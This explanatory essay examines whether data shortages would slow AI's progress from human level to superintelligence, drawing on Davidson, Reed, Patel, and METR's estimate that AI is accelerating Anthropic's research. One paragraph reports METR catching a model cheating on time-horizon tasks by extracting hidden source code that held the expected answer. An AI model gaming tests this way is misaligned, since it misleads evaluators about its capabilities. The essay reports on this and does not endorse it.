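Davidson argues that these problems would slow each step, but progress would still speed up. In an example in the Forethought article, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman without these problems, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If poor data make each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months. The total grows from five months to seven and a half, but the second step is still four times as fast as the first. Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

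The arithmetic is right if the need for data slows every step by the same proportion, but the result changes if data get harder to find with each step above the ceiling. The table uses the earlier simple model of software progress, with *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling in efficiency that would normally take six months.

| Effect of the data problem | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
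| None | 6 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| Every doubling takes 50% longer | 9 months | 3.2 months | 57 months |
| No delay at first, then a delay factor that grows 15% with each doubling | 6 months | 7.5 months | 67 months |

In the last row, progress slows down. With *r* at 1.2, this happens whenever the delay factor grows by more than about 12% per doubling. In Davidson's own example, progress speeds up so sharply that the factor would have to grow more than fourfold from one step to the next for progress to slow down.

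Whether the delay grows depends mainly on who or what checks the AI's work. A proof checker is as reliable for a superhuman proof as for a student's, and the rules of Go determine the winner correctly however strong the players are. Human checking gets harder as the AI gets further ahead of the people doing it. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI researchers would also be unable to judge success on tasks they don't yet understand. AI research falls between these cases, because a firm can measure whether a new algorithm improves a model's test results but may need months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

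The argument also assumes that *r* will stay the same above the ceiling. The estimates of *r* come from years when developers were getting better data from people, and Davidson thinks such improvements may account for a large part of measured software progress. If they account for a third of it and then stop, *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and progress slows with every doubling, but *r* need not change if they continue and only become twice as expensive.

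Davidson gives two reasons the effect might be smaller. First, data may have been getting harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. The estimates of *r* would then already include some of that difficulty, and progress might even accelerate more strongly past the ceiling. However, he thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely. Second, data in many areas are already close to the ceiling, and software progress may not have slowed there. But much of that recent progress has come in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so it may not predict progress in other areas.

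### What large stocks of human data are good for

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one side still wins each game, which gives the program something to learn from. A program that writes random characters will almost never prove a theorem, and it learns very little from a checker that rejects every attempt. Training on human text makes a model good enough to succeed sometimes, and verifiable rewards can then improve it.

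At that stage, a well-chosen set of problems matters more than a huge archive. Yue and colleagues tested a programming model that had trained on about 12,000 problems, and they used 2,000 in their own mathematics experiments. Leading models need a much larger and harder set, which takes skilled people to write. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for several leading developers, told Transformer that a shortage of experts limits how fast it can make them, and that rushing would "just produce slop."

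More human text could still make an AI broader and remove some errors, but leading models get most of that benefit from the public web before they reach human level. Unused private data would shorten the time from human-level to superhuman AI mainly where a firm could turn it into tasks with reliable feedback. Old software that comes with automatic tests is useful for this because an AI can try to improve the software and run the tests, while a collection of essays a thousand times as large may add almost nothing.

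## Would missing data slow the spread to other kinds of work?

An AI could become superhuman at AI research and still be unable to run a factory or negotiate a merger. Its developer would train it mainly on programming, mathematics and machine learning, where computers can check much of the work and the company's staff are experts. General superhuman AI has to exceed people in nearly all fields, so the AI would still have to learn most other kinds of work, and people have left few records of many of them.

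If "human-level" means able to do most intellectual work, waiting for data from other professions delays human-level AI. If the interval from human-level to superhuman AI instead starts when AI research is automated, the same wait makes that interval longer.

### What kind of data would be missing?

In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson separates shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. He credits the distinction to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley.

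| Shortage | What the developer lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data like the data it already has | More programming exercises of the same difficulty |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of the same skills | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems |
| Coverage | Any data on certain knowledge or skills | How to operate the machines in a factory |

A developer with too little data can often reuse text or generate more exercises, and one with poor data can often filter out bad examples or hire better experts. Gaps in coverage are harder to fix because there is nothing yet to reuse or filter. A developer might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anybody built one, including which figures they checked and what they deleted. The developer would then have to record people doing the work, or have the AI attempt it and get feedback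 on the results.

Davidson thinks that missing data could delay even the automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of code but few records of good judgement about which experiments to run. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to new tasks, developers may have to record their researchers' screens or build training exercises for most parts of the job. That would delay the start of the interval under either definition.

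### Why sceptics expect a slow spread

The fullest sceptical argument is in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026, also circulated as *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*), an essay by Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research group GovAI. Reed argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce general superhuman AI. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre, with only tests to guide it, might raise its test scores without getting much better at real work.

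Reed observes that AI gets good at what it can practise. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing programming data. Programming is unusual because the text people left online is the work itself. For most other jobs, the web holds descriptions and advice but no record of somebody doing the job. Reed compares learning from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks better learning methods don't solve this, because no method can learn from data that don't exist.

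Reed doubts that simulation can solve it either. SWE-bench tests AI on problems from real software projects, and Reed writes that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI training for work with no such test would have even more trouble telling whether it had improved. Some information also doesn't exist until somebody tries something. A company finds out whether people want a product by selling it, and no simulation can supply preferences that customers haven't yet shown. Reed calls this last point speculative and says his claim about what data AI companies lack is partly a guess.

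Bradley agrees that AI needs the outside world. Reed quotes his warning against treating an AI company as "a black box separate from the world". Bradley also suggests that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift as AI takes over some of them, so developers would have to put AI to work to learn what the next task requires.

Much expert knowledge is also tacit, meaning that experts use it but can't write it down. In an interview with Transformer, Reed imagined every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, wearing a camera, narrating their work and helping whenever the AI got stuck. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to work out how to use this kind of data. He thinks such obstacles would lengthen the takeoff by several years.

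The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The sample efficiency black hole* that AI, as developers train it now, needs "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field", where a trajectory is a record of somebody carrying out a task step by step. The Dwarkesh Podcast version, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Firms that recruit these experts even advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. A model in training may attempt a textbook problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do it once or twice.

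People who build training exercises report similar limits. McIntyre's company makes exercises that teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. He told Transformer that this work requires specialists in such attacks, and that the supply of top specialists is limited. According to Reed, the company Mechanize says that one engineer spends a week on each of its exercises, repairing one failure observed in a leading model. At that rate, 10,000 exercises would take 200 engineers about a year. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson told Transformer that the market "will find a way". Companies can hire more engineers by spending more, but training more top specialists takes years.

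Patel doesn't think AI has to learn as efficiently as people to automate common office work. A human career is too short to justify having a programmer read every public program as training, but an AI company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. AI could therefore take over one common job after another if companies spend enough on training. Patel expects more difficulty with jobs that regularly involve new kinds of problems, including software engineering.

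### Davidson's reply

Davidson agrees that present methods would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy. He expects AI to replace those methods first:

1. Automated researchers in a data centre look for a way to learn from as little data as people do.
2. They develop it on tasks such as programming and mathematics. They then test it on very different digital tasks, such as accounting software and online games, and on a few real-world ones.
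3. Companies record people at work, and AI learns each job from about as much experience as a person needs, or less.
4. In competitive industries, AI learns to do most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

For the first step, Davidson says developers could improve the algorithms that train a model from scratch, have AI produce practice material from a small amount of real data, or improve "in-context learning", in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. In-context learning already takes far fewer examples than training does, but current models can't use it to build up a skill over months. Davidson thinks that to do that, models would need to store their own internal "thoughts" instead of a list of words.

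The second step depends on distinguishing a trained network from its training method. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, and people now use it to study string theory. Davidson adds that evolution didn't select for learning that transfers this widely, whereas developers can measure how well a method transfers and keep trying until they find one that does.

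His examples are stronger evidence that learning methods transfer than that they can learn from little data. AlphaZero needed a perfect simulator and had to play a vast number of games against itself for each game it learned. Transformers need large collections of pictures or recordings when applied to something new. Human learning is his only example that transfers widely and needs little data. It proves that such a method is possible, but not that AI would find one soon.

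Reed also doubts that researchers in a data centre could choose between learning methods without a varied set of real problems. Davidson answers that the range of tasks a computer can run and check is already vast, and that AI could widen it. This is a good answer for office work, but a weaker one for jobs that depend on touch, trust between people, or events that no computer records.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

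To show how fast companies could gather data, Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras. He says AI would have 300 years' worth of experience in each job within four months, which is about right, since 1,000 people working four months each adds up to 333 years. For a job that only one person does, the AI would have to follow that person like an apprentice, which would take longer.

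At 40 hours a week, the recordings would total about 690,000 hours. At 30 tokens per second, the rate Villalobos and colleagues used for video, that is about 75 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the text Meta used for Llama 3.1. A model with broad earlier training could learn something from the recordings, but current methods need much more data to teach a model a complicated skill well. The recordings would be enough only if the search for a better learning method had succeeded.

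They would also each cover only four months, so none would show a two-year project from start to finish or how a decision turned out after five years. Most would show ordinary workers doing average work, below the human-quality ceiling. An AI could learn to match these workers, but to go far beyond them it would need feedback on its own attempts. Davidson's guess of a year is for automating most work in competitive industries, which is closer to human-level AI than to general superhuman AI.

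### The paradigm tax

Davidson concedes that the automated researchers would face a data problem of their own, because human writing about today's techniques would be little help with the ones they invent. He calls the extra burden of using these new techniques the "paradigm tax".

He starts from the point where a company would make as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human staff. He expects the AIs to be far faster and more numerous than the people but worse at learning from a few examples. So AIs that matched people at using the old techniques could fall below human level at using the ones they invent themselves.

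The company could have AI write the missing material, or it could avoid some new techniques and lose their benefits. Either would slow progress. Davidson expects this slowdown to disappear once AI learns as efficiently as people do. AI might later have the advantage with new techniques, because thousands of copies can practise one at once, while no person has years of experience with something just invented.

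Davidson's guess that data problems would at most double the time covers only the software intelligence explosion, not the later spread to other work. If the explosion would otherwise take a year, doubling that and adding a year for the spread gives three years in total, which is not very far from Reed's "several years longer". They disagree more about where AI would learn. Davidson thinks it could do most of its learning inside a data centre, while Reed thinks it would have to learn other kinds of work by doing them.

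### Has sample efficiency improved?

Davidson's plan needs an enormous gain in sample efficiency. Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The models therefore use roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text, a range Davidson accepts.

Part of the data gap between people and AI models might come from leaving the senses and evolution out of the comparison. People also learn through sight and touch, but Patel replies that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent. Evolution may have given the brain a head start, but he argues that the 3-gigabyte human genome is too small to hold what a model's terabytes of parameters contain. Neither reply proves that the gap is a millionfold. Evolution could have supplied a very good learning method, which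 AI lacks, in far less space than those parameters take up.

Larger models learn more from each token, but size alone would do little to close the gap with people. Under the corrected formula for a language model's loss, a model with unlimited parameters would need about 190 billion tokens to match the loss Chinchilla reached with 1.4 trillion. That is about a seventh as many, but still over 900 times Patel's figure for a person.

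Better algorithms might do more, but the record is unclear. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be about a millionfold. Ho finds that hard to explain by changes in the algorithms, because the two models are fairly similar in design. He suspects that most of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from using a few innovations at larger scale.

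Better data is easy to mistake for better learning. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues point to few sources of progress in the algorithms themselves. Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), attributes 72% of the gain they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the single switch from an older type of network to the transformer.

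All of these figures measure savings in compute, but Davidson's plan requires savings in data. Developers have had little reason to use data more efficiently while they could get more of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year on average.

A few projects limit the data on purpose. In NanoGPT Slowrun, researchers combined several models with 1.8 billion parameters each and trained them on 100 million tokens. According to sdpmas's *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training*, the combination did as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens. That would be a real gain, but a tenfold improvement closes only a small part of a gap that is 100,000-fold or more. ScatterAI's *NanoGPT Researchers Achieve 10x Data Efficiency Gain* (2026) describes it as an early result rather than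 established research. The method also uses extra computing power to save data, and computing power would be scarce during a software intelligence explosion.

An AI has already tried this kind of research. BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on little text, and its smallest English track allows 10 million words, which is less than a year of listening and reading at Patel's rate. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* how their automated research system, Qiushi Engine, surveyed earlier work, designed training methods and tested them. Its first model averaged 42.02 across nine measures, and its second averaged 42.25. The second led the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026, ahead of the best outside entry at 41.80.

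This is a small improvement over human competitors, and the best models were still poor. The ten models that Yang and colleagues compared scored between 36.08 and 40.68 on a test of everyday physical judgement, where guessing would give 37.5. The improvement shows that AI can compete in research on sample efficiency, but there is no sign yet of the leap Davidson expects. A company with far more computing power and better researchers might do much better.

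Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved, and he is unsure that training from scratch will ever match people. He is confident of a fast spread because there are several routes, any of which might work, and because an explosion would produce many years' worth of progress in one year. If the explosion were small, his argument would be much weaker.

### When feedback takes years

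Some results take a long time to arrive, and a better learning method can't speed them up. *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress* points out that it can take years to learn whether a medical treatment works. Reed gives the example of running a company successfully for decades, an outcome that even people don't know how to predict.

An AI that gets results after a day can complete 365 rounds of trial and correction in a year. If results take three months, it can complete four, and if they take five years, it can't complete any. Running more copies lets it try more things in each round but doesn't shorten the rounds.

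An AI could avoid some of the wait for new data by learning from decades of hospital and company records of past decisions and their outcomes. But these records cover only what people chose to do, so an AI would still have to test new ideas. It is also hard to tell from records what a treatment achieved, because doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients.

People also have to wait for feedback, however, and AI only has to outperform them to be superhuman. A system could exceed the best doctors at diagnosis and at choosing among known treatments without knowing how an untried drug would affect patients. Slow feedback therefore gives more reason to doubt that AI would quickly get far beyond human experts than that it would catch up with them.

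### Firms that keep their data to themselves

Much of the missing data belongs to firms whose business depends on it. AI companies now attract business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data, as Forethought's essay acknowledges. A firm that shared its records might help train an AI that its competitors could also use.

Davidson suggests two ways around this. An AI company could offer a firm more than it ever expects to earn, perhaps in the AI company's own shares, because the combined data of many firms would be worth far more than any one firm could make from its own. Or the AI company could train a separate AI for each firm, so that no rival benefits. Separate AIs would learn more slowly, though. If the 1,000 recorded workers came from 50 firms with exclusive deals, each firm's AI would learn from 20 people, with less than seven years of experience between them.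 That might be enough for an AI that learned like a person, but it is very little for present systems.

Davidson also explains how a generous offer for firms' data could fail. Suppose three firms in an industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each if they share equally. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls something scarce and takes $4 of that, leaving the two sellers with 50 cents each. Every firm would therefore like to be the one that holds out, and no pair wants to sell without the third. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

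Davidson worries less about the law. Firms already let cloud providers handle sensitive data, and they could have an AI trained on their own premises, though he expects delays in heavily regulated industries. Employees may also resist training their replacements. His main argument is that once one firm in an industry uses AI, competition will make it hard for the others not to. This is persuasive for businesses such as accountancy firms, but less so for public hospitals, armies and government departments, which don't go bankrupt when others become more efficient. Some organisations might agree to provide data but have little that is usable, if their notes are on paper and each machine stores its own readings.

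Reed concludes that firms and governments with useful data have more power than they realise, and he wants them to use it. AI companies might respond by entering industries themselves. For instance, one could build its own factories and have its workers wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed thinks this could well happen, but that it would be slow and very expensive.

### Would Google be better placed?

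A company with many products and employees can avoid some of these negotiations. Reed makes an exception to his argument for work that AI companies do themselves, mainly programming and some marketing, communications and legal work. He adds in a footnote that for Google such data "may well constitute a crucial resource", but he doesn't say how large the advantage might be.

Google does have records of many kinds of work in progress. Its document and spreadsheet programs keep earlier versions of a file, which show some of the steps behind the result. It also employs people who sell advertising, design chips, run data centres and deal with regulators, and it could record their work without buying data from another firm. YouTube has videos of people repairing engines and laying bricks. These record the work more directly than written advice does, but they don't capture how much force a mechanic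 uses.

Most of the documents belong to Google's customers, though, so using them would raise the same privacy problems as using customers' email. The files also rarely show whether a forecast came true or a plan worked. Google's rivals have useful records too. Microsoft's office programs hold similar files, and OpenAI and Anthropic can see where their models fail when people use them at work.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had most of what Reed says AI needs. Its cars gathered their own data on real roads, feedback came quickly, and it didn't depend on other firms to share data. Even so, the project, which Google started in 2009, didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data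 as a teenager, even if the teenager's whole life counts as practice. If AI still needed that much more data than people after automating AI research, Google would have to repeat this effort in field after field, and its users' data would help in only some of them.

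## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at one leading company. In November 2026 METR, the nonprofit that measures AI's time horizons, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR guessed that most of the speed-up came from researchers using AI. Better AI and faster research could therefore start reinforcing each other before AI reaches human level or can do research alone.

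But the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development may still be too weak to sustain itself, and Anthropic was adding computers the whole time. Its recent progress is therefore better evidence about how soon human-level AI might arrive than about how much a firm could then improve it using only the computers it already had.

### How researchers measure the pace

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and chooses these numbers so that a formula comes as close as possible to the scores the models really got:

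*score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

Here *a* measures how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Models far above that level will all score close to 100%, so an easy test can't distinguish between them.

The index has no natural unit, so a claim that progress has doubled applies only to points on this scale. Another scale could give a different answer, as with chess ratings.

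METR's time horizons use a more concrete unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A stricter version uses an 80% success rate.

By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a five-point gain on the index corresponds to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, according to a September 2026 Noahpinion article on self-improving AI by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam. A gain of 15 points a year would therefore double the horizon about every four months.

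*METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. Until then, developers can expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power.

Time horizons have also become harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

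### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had far better access to Anthropic's records than outsiders usually get. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it a week later as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews.

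In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it examined. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents.

In its main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on tests in the past year as in the two years before it.

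The interval covers only statistical error. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an error. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's models look relatively weaker than they are.

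A sudden jump could also look like steady acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, replots METR's chart, which shows a recent trend of 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. The same data also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. On that reading, Anthropic would gain about 25 points in the coming year instead of 29, which is still much faster than the earlier 15.

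A sceptic looking only at Anthropic's public models could explain everything by the jump. As thezvi points out, the unreleased models make that difficult. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says they are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than its measurement. Most project staff thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

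### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any private information from the assessment. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that its conclusions depended on this evidence, but outsiders have to trust that judgement. METR also depends on AI companies for future access. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

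Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. He had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, but found it hard to say how much AI was helping. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

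Earlier, in August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast, without saying how close its estimate was to double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

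METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR still agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Both the Epoch index and Anthropic's version mostly measure work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements two weeks after the Anthropic assessment. METR has tried to widen its tests by adding longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, it had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of those tests useful.

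A doubling on checkable tasks could therefore coincide with much slower progress in judgement. According to Infobae, METR also listed reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, such as AI taking over more research tasks.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the round numbers above, Anthropic now gains 14 more points a year than it used to, and AI's growing help would account for about 11 of them. Without that help, the company would gain about 18 points a year instead of 29, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast.

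METR calls this guess very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not one of them.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

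*if mythos actually made anthropic employees 4x more* explains why a large speedup on part of the work can produce a much smaller speedup overall. When AI relieves the tightest bottleneck, the next one limits the pace. For example, if AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of a project and no faster at the rest, the project takes about 54% of its old time, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast. A twelvefold speedup on part of the work could therefore be consistent with METR's estimate for the company.

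The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi. But Anthropic's researchers still direct the work, and METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Staff did describe "signs of life" in that direction.

### Faster progress on a growing stock of computers

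METR found that the growth of training compute had not sped up, but that leaves open how much its continued growth contributed to AI progress. Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising about fourfold a year, so its progress so far doesn't show what it could do on fixed hardware.

Suppose half of Anthropic's gain of 15 points a year before October 2025 came from more computing power and half from better software. If computing power kept adding 7.5 points a year while the total rose to 29, software's contribution must have risen from 7.5 points to 21.5. Anthropic might then still gain 21.5 points a year without any new computers, which is more than the 15 it gained before.

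That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that software research would go equally well without new machines. The AI agents that speed up the research also run on those machines. At OpenAI, the agents' daily working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. If Anthropic's use of agents grew similarly, some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI also required more computing power. Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms, some of which help only at large scale.

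METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would block Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months, but it is not confident about this. Anthropic has also reserved large amounts of future hardware, so the finding doesn't apply to a company limited to the hardware it already owns. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress might have helped to separate the effects of software from those of hardware, but they are among the parts Anthropic removed.

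Separating the two could become harder. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Better AI brings in more money, which buys more computers, which help to train better AI. This is a feedback loop, but each cycle has to wait for chips and data centres.

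### A smaller effect at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about its research than Anthropic has, and its figures suggest a weaker feedback loop. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often AI agents completed real research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and did badly at writing the code that runs finished models (25%).

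The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each researcher about 1.67 times as productive.

If researchers account for a third of research effort and computing for two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's example, that raises the team's output by about 19%. The answer about computing power gives an increase of about 27%. These are rough conversions of people's guesses, but they are far below a doubling.

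OpenAI's test scores also show only a small acceleration. According to the same Russian report, OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but some of the gap may come from the different dates and versions of the index.

OpenAI's researchers said that most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came from people, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with an AI agent. Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research, or METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 may be closer to the truth for Anthropic too.

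### Naam's case for a weak loop

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post from November, Naam says he thinks tests of AI exaggerate how much it can contribute to research. In OpenAI's data for the first seven months of 2026, agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, GPT-5.6 Sol should have reached that rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He adds that the gap between such projections and AI's performance on real work widened between June and October.

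OpenAI's newer figures seem to contradict him, since success on tasks of two to four hours doubled. Both can be true. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two success rates for March and the two for October gives these rough horizons:

- At a 50% success rate, the horizon grew from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 10 minutes.
- At an 80% success rate, it grew only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

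The curve is based on only two points for each month, and the 80% figures are far below the task lengths used to draw it, but they are close to Naam's 15 minutes. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. An agent that fails half the time is still useful to a researcher who can quickly spot the failures, but it is little use for running a month-long project alone, because one unnoticed mistake can ruin the rest of the work. This could explain why AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly as an assistant.

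As the agents improved, OpenAI's staff may also have given them harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' progress.

Naam concludes from such data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy, that means *k* is roughly 0.1 to 0.2. An improvement worth one unit would lead to another 0.1 to 0.2 units, then a tenth to a fifth of that, and so on, for a total of 1.11 to 1.25 units. Better AI would therefore speed up research a little before the effect faded.

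METR and Naam use different evidence. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, including unreleased ones, then judged how much of the change was due to AI. Naam looks at what agents can do on their own, so he gives little weight to agents that fail alone but help a person work faster. He relies mainly on OpenAI's public data and makes little use of Anthropic's because he thinks Anthropic has released too little detail. METR's method would not detect poor judgement that the tests don't measure.

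Even a doubling due entirely to AI wouldn't refute Naam. Anthropic's researchers may have gained a great deal from their first capable assistants and might gain less from slightly better ones. If the loop were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising after the hardware stopped growing, and we can't tell whether it would from one year of figures from a growing company.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think the threshold for an intelligence explosion is nearer than Naam does. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They cite a July 2026 paper by the economist Tom Cunningham and others for the view that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems are probably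 approaching it.

### Forecasts of the interval

Nobody can measure the time from human-level to superhuman AI yet, so researchers have to forecast it. Their forecasts define the start and end of this period differently, and only some assume that hardware stays fixed.

| Forecast | The clock starts when AI... | It stops when AI... | Answer | May hardware grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 | does most human professions at least as well as a typical person | greatly surpasses every person in most professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 75% within 30 (medians) | Yes |
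| AI Impacts' survey, 2022 | does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 60% within 30 (medians) | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | can do the work of an AI researcher | has made about a decade's progress in algorithms | A year or less | Not needed |
| AI 2027 scenario, 2025 | outdoes the best human programmers in AI research | is far better than the best people at every intellectual task | Nine months | Yes |
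| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | does all AI research | has made over 3 years' progress at recent rates, or over 10 | 60% or 20% chance within 1 year | No |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | does all AI research | progresses ten times as fast as today | About 1.5 years, if nothing else holds it back | No |

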